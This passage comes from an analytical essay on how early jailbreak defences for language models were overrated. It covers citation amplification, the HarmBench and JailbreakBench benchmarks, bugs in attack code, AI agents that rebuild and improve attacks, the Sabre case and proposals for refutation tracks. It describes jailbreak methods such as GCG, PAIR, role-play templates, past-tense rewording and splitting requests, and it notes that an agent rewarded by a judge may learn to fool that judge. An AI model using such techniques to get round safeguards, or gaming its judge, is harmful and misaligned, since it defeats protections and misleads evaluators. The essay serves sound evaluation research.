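### Citation distortion in other sciences

Other fields have seen much more serious cases of claims gaining authority through citation. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers and identified three kinds of distortion. Citation bias is leaving out papers that weaken or refute a claim. Amplification is repeating the claim in papers that add no data about it. Invention includes turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it as one.

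Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for removing bowel tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes a network of 72 studies in which a paper questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation, food and water through literature back to the 1960s, and counted how often a chain of citations ended in a paper that gave no source for the claim or did not make it.

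Amplification fits the jailbreak literature best. Introductions and surveys repeated the filter and SmoothLLM results without retesting them, and each repetition made the results look better supported. The general claim in *Don't Say No* is a mild case of invention. Citation bias is much less evident, because people who publish new attacks have a strong incentive to show that old defences fail. In medicine, by contrast, a researcher who believes in a treatment may gain nothing by citing evidence against it.

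The evidence is also easier to check in computing. Greenberg's claim depended on laboratory work with patients' tissue, whereas anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run a perplexity filter on new prompts. Even so, it was two years before Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested SmoothLLM.

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers whose findings failed to replicate were cited more than papers whose findings held up. According to *A New Replication Crisis*, a press article from their university (UC San Diego), replicable papers were cited "153 times less", which appears to mean 153 fewer citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to results that seem more interesting.

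Later evidence is more encouraging. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers before and after someone failed to replicate them. They estimated that the papers then averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of 24.1, a fall of 14%, and that the gap grew over time. The study was observational, so something other than the failed replication may have caused part of the decline. It also did not separate approving citations from critical ones. If a larger share of the later citations were critical, approving citations fell by more than 14%.

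These findings apply only partly to the early jailbreak results, because those results were mostly replicable. Other researchers ran perplexity filters on stored GCG strings and got the same result as Jain and colleagues, which a replication project would have counted as a success. Repeating the test exactly would not have exposed the mistake of drawing conclusions about attackers in general from a test of one search method.

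Computational biology is a closer parallel because its results also depend on running someone else's code. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average than those without. This agrees with Chu and colleagues' finding about runnable benchmarks and suggests that researchers are more likely to cite work they can use. But a weak test can also be easy to run, and the list of refusal phrases from the GCG code became popular despite measuring success badly.

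### What peer review would have changed

Peer review had not kept weak defences out of the research on image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues, and later Tramèr and colleagues, broke most of the peer-reviewed defences they examined. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, writes in *yet another broken defense* that he has personally broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. Acceptance was therefore poor evidence that a defence worked. Carlini's counts can't show whether published defences are better on average than unpublished ones, because he may have been more likely to examine prominent papers.

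Reviewers may have improved the SmoothLLM paper in some ways, but the 2025 journal version still described the defence as resistant to adaptive GCG, based on a single poor adaptive attack.

Reviewers have little time to do what Carlini did. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that the conference received 19,525 valid submissions and that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per reviewer. Even Carlini needed up to two days to check a defence for image classifiers. At that speed, checking four such defences could take more than a week of full-time work, and most reviewers are less practised at breaking them.

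Reviewers also can't be relied on to notice a missing caveat. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers from recent language processing conferences, most of them accepted, that cited works which appear not to exist. Reviewers who miss an invented reference are unlikely to look up a real one and see that its claims were more cautious.

Many researchers seem to have reached a similar view. Eleven of the 15 academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed complained that reviews were poor or too strict. Ten also worried about the lack of quality control in preprints. Most thought that neither preprints nor peer-reviewed papers were better by default.

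Preprints can also make peer review less independent. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer-science conferences admitted searching online for papers they were assigned. They also cite a study in which less confident reviewers were more likely to give high scores to papers with well-known authors. A reviewer who already knows a paper as a standard reference may find it harder to question, though reading public criticism of it might also help the reviewer.

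The strongest argument for preprints is that they made corrections faster. Within weeks of the baseline study, Zhu and colleagues posted an attack that got past perplexity filters. Circuit breakers appeared in June 2024, and Schwinn and Geisler posted their re-test in July. Journal publication took longer. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* received Meade and colleagues' paper on the transfer of GCG strings in July 2024 and published it in August 2025, more than two years after the GCG paper appeared. Reviewed venues can be faster. Schwinn and colleagues posted their warning about faulty evaluations in October 2023, and it appeared in the proceedings of a NeurIPS workshop from the same year.

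If Jain and colleagues had waited a year for a conference to accept their study, later researchers would have lacked a set of honestly reported baselines and might have relied instead on papers with fewer caveats. A good reviewer could have asked for a test with hand-written jailbreaks, which Alon and Kamfonas had already shown could pass a perplexity detector. That test would have made the filter's limits harder to overlook, but only further research could show whether a better search method was possible.

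Some preprints deserve their authority even though no journal published them. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Miura and Sakata report that the three have more than 6,000 citations in total. Other mathematicians could check the proof step by step because the papers set out the argument. A test of a defence is harder to check. The paper may describe every experiment accurately but leave out an attack that would have succeeded, and readers won't see the weakness unless they think of that attack themselves.

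## Shared benchmarks and replication tools

Anyone who tests a new defence has to choose the harmful requests, the attacks and the judge, and a poor choice of any of them can make the defence look stronger than it is. A shared benchmark fixes some of these choices in advance. HarmBench appeared in February 2024 and JailbreakBench soon afterwards. Either would have quickly shown how narrow the defences of 2023 were, because both include readable jailbreaks as well as GCG strings. But a benchmark contains only attacks that are already known, so a defence that passes it can still fail against a new one.

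### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that by early 2024 researchers were testing automated attacks in at least nine different ways. Most of these evaluations used fewer than 100 distinct requests, and they rarely compared the same attacks. Researchers had also overlooked the length of the responses they collected. Changing that length could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30% when success was judged by phrase matching, presumably because a longer response has more room for a refusal phrase.

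HarmBench fixes the length of the responses that models generate at 512 tokens. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Researchers may use 100 of the behaviours to develop a method, but must keep the other 410 for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked well on every target and no defence that held against every attack.

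They also tested judges on three kinds of response: a refusal followed by the harmful content, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful content that answered a different request. Many judges from earlier papers failed. A list of refusal phrases, the judge used for the GCG, baseline-defence and SmoothLLM results, gets all three wrong because it only checks for those phrases. This test needs no attack and very little computation, and it would have exposed that judge's weakness in 2023.

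*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to catch defences that work by refusing everything. It flags a defence only if the defended model refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a lax limit. Llama 2 refused over 60% of them with no defence, which may help explain why so few attacks worked on it.

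To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and added 100 harmless examples. Phrase matching was right 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless responses. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were each right about 90% of the time. They picked Llama 3 because anyone can download it and no company can change it without notice. They do not allow attacks or defences to use this judge internally, since a method could then become tuned to the judge's mistakes.

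The two benchmarks differ most in how they treat attacks. HarmBench supplies standard attack code, while JailbreakBench does not standardise the code because a good attack may need to differ for each defence. It stores the prompts that attacks produce, along with the responses, the verdicts and the number of queries. Its public leaderboard accepts any kind of attack and lists the access each one needs, from full access to the model down to an ordinary chat window. Attackers may not change the developer's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's response.

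Success rates from JailbreakBench and HarmBench are still not directly comparable, because JailbreakBench collects 150 tokens per response by default, less than a third as many as HarmBench.

### The 2023 defences against stored attacks

Chao and colleagues ran three of the early defences against stored prompts from four attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, in per cent. The hand-written jailbreak is a popular role-play template from a public website. PRS, which Boreiko and colleagues also tested, is the random search with a long fixed template.

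| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| PAIR | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Hand-written | 90 | 90 | 73 | 1 |
| PRS | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 |

The GCG row matches the findings of 2023, but the other rows show how few attacks those findings covered. The leaderboard dates the hand-written template to March 2023, six months before Jain and colleagues posted their baseline study. They could therefore have run the test that shows the filter has no effect on this template by copying one prompt. All four designers of SmoothLLM were on the JailbreakBench team, so they helped publish the figures that qualify their own earlier claims.

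SmoothLLM looks much better on Llama 2 in the same benchmark. With no defence, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, PAIR and the hand-written template on none, and PRS on 90%. With SmoothLLM, all four rates were zero. A designer who tested only on Llama 2 could have reported a perfect score on a respected benchmark, even though SmoothLLM let most of the PRS prompts through on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Erase-and-check looks like the strongest of the three, as Chao and colleagues said. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues had already bypassed it in 2023 by rewording the harmful request, and none of the benchmark's stored prompts was designed to do that. Chao and colleagues also used Llama Guard as the filter inside erase-and-check, so much of the protection may have come from Llama Guard recognising the request rather than from deleting parts of the prompt.

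Chao and colleagues tested the defences with prompts that attackers had made for undefended models, and called this "possibly the simplest type of evaluation". They wrote that such tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and hoped that easy access to the defences would encourage people to write adaptive attacks.

Circuit breakers show that a standard set of requests is not enough to test a defence well. They stopped most automated attacks on HarmBench requests, but people using a chat interface got past them far more often, and so did the attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained later. A leaderboard with a fixed set of automated attacks would have ranked circuit breakers near the top, repeating the error of 2023 despite better requests and a better judge.

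### Why fixed attacks worked better for images

Research on image classifiers had already produced AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks, and RobustBench, a leaderboard whose code JailbreakBench adapted for its own website. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists AutoAttack as an "ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks". "Parameter-free" means the attacks have no settings to adjust for each defence, so a defence's designer can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones, deliberately or not.

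*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach is harder to copy for language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, so the test needs no judge. Every attack works under the same small limit on how much it may change each image. Attacks with full access to an undefended classifier almost always broke it completely, whatever its size, so if the same attacks failed against a defended classifier, the defence had probably made some difference.

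Automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence. In JailbreakBench, for example, GCG succeeded only 3% of the time against undefended Llama 2, so a low success rate with a defence added is almost no evidence that the defence works.

Researchers studying attacks on image models also had a simple way to find broken tests. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so if the attack fails, something is wrong with the test. This check is not available for text, because attackers on language models may already write whatever they like and their automated searches still fail. Schwinn and Geisler ran a similar check on the circuit breakers defence by attacking the model's embeddings, which an attacker can adjust as finely as the colours of an image. They expected such an attack to succeed, but the original version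 mostly failed, and they found that its search was at fault.

According to Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, the image leaderboards also excluded defences that were difficult to evaluate, such as those that used randomness or steps without a usable gradient. SmoothLLM uses both, and a paraphraser or a filter with a threshold would also have been hard to admit. The image leaderboards were therefore reliable partly because they excluded the kinds of defence with which jailbreak research began. A jailbreak leaderboard with the same rule would be easier to trust, but it would leave out the filters that commercial services use.

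Even for images, the standard attacks were not enough to test defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, but they had to design an attack for each one.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranks models without relying on a fixed set of attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found such jailbreaks for under $300 each in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none below an estimated $14,000 in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Jain and colleagues similarly proposed measuring attacks by the computation they require. A defence that blocks only gibberish would do badly on FAR.AI's measure, since a readable jailbreak costs almost nothing to try. But the estimates depend on the testers' skill, and somebody else may find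 a cheaper jailbreak.

### Bugs in the attack code

An attack may also be weak because of a programming error. While building the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox (2025), researchers mainly at the Technical University of Munich found and fixed several bugs that affect existing attack code. The toolbox brings together 12 attacks and several sets of harmful and harmless requests. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users whose settings differ from the published ones.

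One of these bugs makes attacks look too strong. GCG searches over tokens, but a real attacker can send only text, which the service then splits into tokens. Some token sequences never result from any text, so an attack that relies on one works only in the laboratory. Earlier tools checked the attack string on its own and missed cases in which its first or last characters merge with the text next to it. In 3,000 runs of GCG, a check of the whole conversation rejected 2% more candidate strings and affected 94% of the runs.

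Other bugs, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, make attacks weaker. Correcting the token handling raised the success rates of the same attacks on the same requests by up to 28% on some models. A designer who tested a defence with the faulty code would have credited the defence with part of that difference.

The toolbox also records how much computation an attack uses to find a prompt and, separately, to collect responses to it. Such a record would have made it obvious that the study comparing 392 responses per request with a single response was unfair. But *AdversariaLLM* is designed for defences that are part of the model, and does not yet directly support added defences such as SmoothLLM. Anyone repeating the main tests of 2023 would still have to write and connect the defence themselves.

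### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Benchmarks go out of date because somebody has to read each new paper and turn its method into working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) gives this job to AI agents. One agent plans the program from the paper, another writes it, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. Turning an attack into code this way takes 28 minutes on average, and the July version covers 30 attacks.

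In November, *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a lighter method. A language model extracts the steps of an attack from a paper into a structured description, with links to the supporting passages. Fixed rules turn the description into a reusable package, which another model uses to write prompts for particular requests. The table compares reproduced attack success rates with those in the original papers. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the reproduced rate was lower.

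| | *Jailbreak Foundry* | *Paper2Skill* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks compared | 30 | 6 |
| Average gap | +0.26 | −0.22 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 5.7 | 16.7 |
| Largest shortfall | −16.0 | −34.0 |
| Largest excess | +20.0 | +37.5 |

Both averages are close to zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, so they are weak evidence that any particular attack is a faithful copy. Six of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* differed from the published rate by more than ten points. In *Paper2Skill*, one method with a published rate of 28% scored 65.5%, and another with a published rate of 87% scored 53%. Wu and colleagues ran each method once, and acknowledge that the close averages do not show that the copies are equivalent.

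Fang and colleagues also had their agents do an extra round of repairs whenever a copy fell more than ten points short of the original, but not when it overshot. Six attacks went through this round, which raised the overall average by about two points. Without it, the copies would have been slightly weaker than the originals on average. The largest overshoot arose partly because the copy retried failed attempts more persistently than the original, so it may be a different, stronger attack.

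Copies of five attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when made from the paper alone, and 86.3% when made with the original code as well. For one complicated attack, the code raised the success rate by 49 percentage points. Papers evidently leave out details that matter, which is consistent with Derya and Sunar being unable to repeat JBShield's adaptive test.

Where possible, Fang and colleagues used each paper's own judge and definition of success. This is the right way to check a replication, but it carries over any error in the judge. Their replication matched the published success rate of DeepInception on GPT-4 to within half a percentage point, although Nguyen and colleagues' judges had disagreed about whether that attack worked at all on other models. *Jailbreak Foundry* can expose results that nobody can reproduce, but the main results of 2023 were reproducible.

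It is more useful for countering the habit of testing with only one attack. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and the average success rate was 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, the rates ranged from zero to 94%. A researcher who happened to pick an attack that scored zero would have drawn the same kind of conclusion as the researchers who first tested the perplexity filter.

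So far the system covers only attacks that do not need access to a model's internals, which excludes GCG. Fang and colleagues have not yet applied it to papers on defences, which they name as a next step. *Paper2Skill* mostly prepares its messages in advance and cannot adjust them to a model's replies, so it would add little to a static evaluation of a new defence. It saves tokens mainly in reading the paper. Building a package took about 33,000 tokens, compared with a reported 3.9 million for an attack in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Writing each test case then took about 70,000 more, so a test with 520 requests would use over 36 million.

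### Whether AI can do the re-testing

Other researchers had tested and broken more than 50 published image defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues doubted that this would happen again with language models, because large models are expensive to run, attacks on them are inefficient, and adapting an attack to a defence takes a lot of human work. Many researchers would therefore lack the money or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues' re-test of twelve defences shows that such work is possible, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

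Much of this objection would disappear if AI agents could break defences without help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests that ability on defences for image classifiers. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. A defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level. Scoring requires no judge and does not depend on how the agent broke the defence.

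Much of the work was finding defences to test. The researchers searched over 600,000 papers, picked 211 defences that had public code, and tried to run them. Most still didn't run after a few hours of effort, usually because they relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 versions of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 that two researchers had rewritten as exercises for students.

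The agent that did best on the real defences in the March 2025 version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 into a form it could attack, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. It also broke 13 of the 24 exercises. Running a model on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so running even the most expensive model on all 75 would cost about $280.

The latest scores come from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%, compared with 87% of the exercises. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so current systems would probably do better.

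The agents' failures are at least as informative as their failure rate. When some defences had obfuscated gradients, the fault that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018, the agent followed the misleading gradient and never found the right remedy. Giving it the paper that had already broken the defence made no significant difference. The agent cost under four dollars to run, but treating its failure as a sign of robustness would have repeated the best-known mistake in the field.

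Agents can also work on the search methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly rewrites attack algorithms similar to GCG and keeps the changes that score better. The resulting algorithms beat the best existing ones on standard jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, and they also worked on models and tasks that weren't used to develop them. Jain and colleagues had left open whether anyone could build a much better search, and an agent can now do part of the work of building one within a fixed computing budget.

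Automation therefore only partly answers the objection about cost. It lowers the cost of showing that a defence is weak, because a successful attack is convincing whether a person or an agent found it. It helps much less in showing that a defence is strong, since an agent's failed attack is no better evidence than the designer's. In jailbreak research, an agent rewarded by a judge may also learn to fool the judge, so people still have to read the results. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a thorough test should include human attackers, and their time is expensive.

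Even so, limited testing by an agent would have been useful in 2023. The attacks that later defeated the whole-prompt filter and the paraphraser used little more than extra prose and careful wording, and an agent told to look for weaknesses might well have tried them.

### The case for narrower problems

Two position papers argue that better tools will not be enough while the problem remains vague. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues want more researchers to study questions with clear answers, alongside the broader work. For example, they suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how well a search method finds it.

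The second suggestion addresses the weak point in the baseline study. Jain and colleagues could have estimated how often their search missed a solution by testing it on problems known to have one, like those Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had already used. The Purple Problem (2024) applied a similar idea to defences.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues also want researchers to work on open models that do not change, and to test new defences against a broad set of well-documented attacks, not just the latest one. Such testing would have exposed the weaknesses of the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, which their designers tested mainly against an attack a few months old, but not those of circuit breakers, which did well against nine kinds of attack.

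They take seriously the main objection to their view, which is that simple problems can draw attention away from real attacks. As an example, they note that people, not automated searches, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. They also accept that language may give defenders an advantage that images did not, because a classifier can judge the meaning of a prompt or response.

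Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr are more pessimistic. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which they presented at ICML 2026, they warn that another decade of work may produce little. They argue that the fixed limit on changes to an image was artificial but let researchers compare methods, and that jailbreak research has nothing like it. Like Kim and colleagues, they warn that a defence can score almost perfectly just because its output filter resembles the judge.

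Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They agree that the image problem was a simplification, but note that researchers could have defined similarly simple problems for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, and mostly chose not to.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image recognition, because a classifier has to label every kind of image correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. The counterargument is that a person can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say.

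Some researchers and companies hold that layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough, even if no layer is secure by itself. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated system whose details are secret, so its security may look better than it is.

The last view is that progress is already visible, because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of the average case, but that the worst case has barely improved. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 are some evidence that the worst case has improved, since the two strongest models withstood every attack in a test designed to find jailbreaks that work reliably. But the test had a limited budget, and it measured whole commercial systems, which Rando and colleagues think produce evidence that is hard to interpret.

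They do not want everyone to study formal problems. Showing that a widely used model can cause serious harm is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. They ask that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it by the right standard. Jain and colleagues mostly aimed for the second and labelled their results as baselines, but others cited the numbers as measures of real security.

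The guarantees of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were formal results, narrow and measurable in the way these papers recommend. Problems arose when people treated them as claims about jailbreaks in general. Benchmarks and precise definitions cannot prevent researchers from making that generalization in an abstract.

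## Review rules and venues for refutation

Reviewers can ask researchers to tone down an overstated result in an abstract, which a benchmark can't do. They can also check whether a test used suitable attacks and whether its numbers make sense. They rarely have time to run the code or invent an attack that the designers missed.

Careful reading can still reveal a lot. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen re-tests by reading the paper for reasons the defence might fail, before building an attack.

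### Questions to ask about a defence

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues contains a checklist for this kind of reading. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in defences that later failed. They wrote the list for image classifiers, but most of it also applies to language models. The 2023 papers already contained the answers to several of its questions.

Reviewers can check whether a defence's designers adapted their attack to the defence and whether this made the attack more effective. SmoothLLM failed this check in its own published results, where the tailored strings were often less effective than ordinary GCG strings. For defences that use randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably at fault. A reviewer could have asked Robey and colleagues to try this with SmoothLLM's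 random character changes.

A reviewer can check how the success rate changes with the attacker's budget. If doubling the number of search steps raises the rate, the original search was too short. Allowing a longer string should never lower the rate, because the attacker could still use a shorter one. Yet in the baseline study, adapted strings of 20 tokens broke the model less often than strings of ten, which points to a poor search rather than a strong defence. Jain and colleagues published both results, and a reviewer could have asked them to improve the search before they compared text with images.

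The 2019 checklist has no item on whether people tried to break the defence, because programs were much better than people at fooling image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues point out that with language models, skilled people still often succeed where automated attacks fail. They advise academics to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand and to give outsiders an easy way to try it. Almost any human test of the perplexity filter would have exposed its weakness.

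To show how a defence affects ordinary users, Carlini and colleagues ask for its accuracy on harmless inputs and, if it rejects some inputs, a curve showing how many harmless ones it rejects at each threshold. Where attacks are rare and do little damage, even a small loss for ordinary users may be too much. The two filter papers handled this well, reporting their false alarms and warning that there were too many. The SmoothLLM paper handled it badly because it played down the damage to ordinary performance that it reported.

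Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and one of the strongest image defences did not satisfy them all. Designers can also fill it in without telling the reader much. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes a completed checklist in its appendix. The threat model entry mostly lists components that the defence lacks, such as a denoiser, and doesn't say what the attacker may change. Other entries are more useful, including one that names an attack designed for that model.

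### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which cleans up an image before a classifier labels it. Its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero by correcting one line of code. Sabre appears to be the defence Carlini later used as an example in the talk to alignment researchers.

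Some of the warning signs were in the paper. On a speech-recognition task, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% with one. In another test, Sabre's accuracy was about 93% even though the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the paper, and asked for one cause for concern. GPT-4 identified both problems, but Carlini had told it which paragraph or figure to look at, so this doesn't show that it could have reviewed the paper alone.

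The designers replied that their method removes noise from normal data as well as from attacked data, which would explain the higher accuracy. They also said, correctly, that a given search may not find a successful attack even if one must exist, but this means their test could not support a claim of robustness. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work.

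Nobody could have found the cause of these strange results by reading the paper. Sabre had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with a crude estimate, so the attack searched in the wrong direction. After Carlini reported this, the designers changed the code three times. The table gives the accuracy on small colour photographs after each of Carlini's corrections.

| Version of the code | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy under attack |
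|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Removed the crude estimate | 0% |
| Second | Added a step that rounds pixel values | Replaced the rounding step's faulty gradient | 0% |
| Late May 2024 | Rewrote about 300 lines, with new rounding | Ignored the rounding during the search | 0% |
| 4 June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of the search | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the classifier because the designers had not released one. According to Carlini, the designers first said they had accidentally left the rounding out of the original release, and later said the code without rounding matched their experiments. Carlini could not reproduce the published figures with that code, which gave 100% accuracy under the paper's own attack where the paper reported 93%.

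A qualified reviewer could therefore have rejected Sabre from the paper alone, but only someone who ran the code could learn how weak it was. Running the code would have helped less with the jailbreak defences of 2023, because it would mostly have confirmed the reported results. The main problem with those defences was the choice of attacks used to test them, which anyone could see in the papers.

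### A track for refutations

Carlini posted the refutation of Sabre online as a preprint, so people who read only the conference paper may never see it. Few researchers do this kind of work. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed a defence against adversarial examples.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that the main conferences review and publish refutations and critiques separately and link each one to the paper it criticises. They write that conferences, unlike journals, generally have no editors who can attach a correction or force a retraction. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims, or to smaller venues that attract less attention. One published critique of a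 well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

Reviewers for the new track would judge whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, helps later research and deals with influential work. They would reject quibbles over minor details or credit. The original authors could respond. Reviews might not be anonymous, because the evidence could include public exchanges between the two sides.

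Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the name "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still mislead people. The perplexity filter's results on stored GCG strings are a good example.

Three of the team wrote a sample submission critiquing min-p, a method for choosing each token that a language model writes. The min-p paper had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025, and the conference chose it for a talk. The critique began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. Schaeffer (2025) recounts in a blog post that the student came to feel that selective reporting could make any such method look best.

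Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the original min-p team had collected human ratings for two rival methods but reported them for only one, leaving out a third of all ratings. They then compared min-p with both rivals on quality and diversity at three levels of randomness. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons. Because some of twelve tests may succeed by chance, they also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, and only one result passed. The claim that min-p "consistently" scored higher therefore lacked support.

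Their own abstract goes too far in the other direction by stating that the ratings demonstrate that min-p did not outperform the other methods. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, and chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significant result at the usual threshold. The twelve tests are not independent, because the same people rated all the methods, but the data are compatible with a small advantage for min-p.

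Checking the ratings required only published data, but checking the benchmark results took about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, or 250 days on a single one. That is more than any conference could expect of a reviewer. The original team responded to the criticism by adding the missing ratings to a table, running a new human study and removing a claim about how many software projects used min-p.

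Schaeffer and colleagues concede that a refutation track could attract petty or personal attacks, and that refutations can be wrong. In one case, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported that a new image defence was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that important refutations already appear in the main tracks and sometimes win awards. Their case rests partly on anecdotes, several of which are disputes involving members of their own team.

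A right of reply would help to correct unfair critiques. As another safeguard, Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, not only those on which their attacks worked best.

### What conferences have adopted

NeurIPS published the proposal as a position paper in 2025 and featured it in a panel discussion, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. Its 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, has two tracks that partly overlap with the proposal.

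One venue for refutations is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and is now an official NeurIPS track. The organisers write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first, and the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment and limits it to papers that test claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. That excludes the original 2023 preprints, though the 2025 journal version of SmoothLLM might qualify.

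The Evaluations & Datasets Track, formerly Datasets & Benchmarks, is closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. NeurIPS invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results, and publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. The call sets no limit on the age of the work examined, so a re-test of the perplexity filter would fit. Neither call includes a commitment to link from the original paper to the critique, which was a central part of the proposal.

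ICLR's 2027 call for papers mentions no track for refutations or replications, but it states that rejected and withdrawn submissions will stay public under their authors' names, so readers can at least find out that a defence paper was not accepted. Among software-engineering conferences, ISSRE's *Call for Papers* announces a new track for replications and negative results, and ICPC's 2027 *Call for Papers* also includes one.

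In July and August, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a volunteer effort, invited people to have AI agents check the conference's papers claim by claim. It offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and $4,000 of credit in prizes. Such an effort could uncover bugs like Sabre's, but it rewards people for testing a paper's claims rather than for trying attacks that the designers left out.

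### Who would pay for better checks

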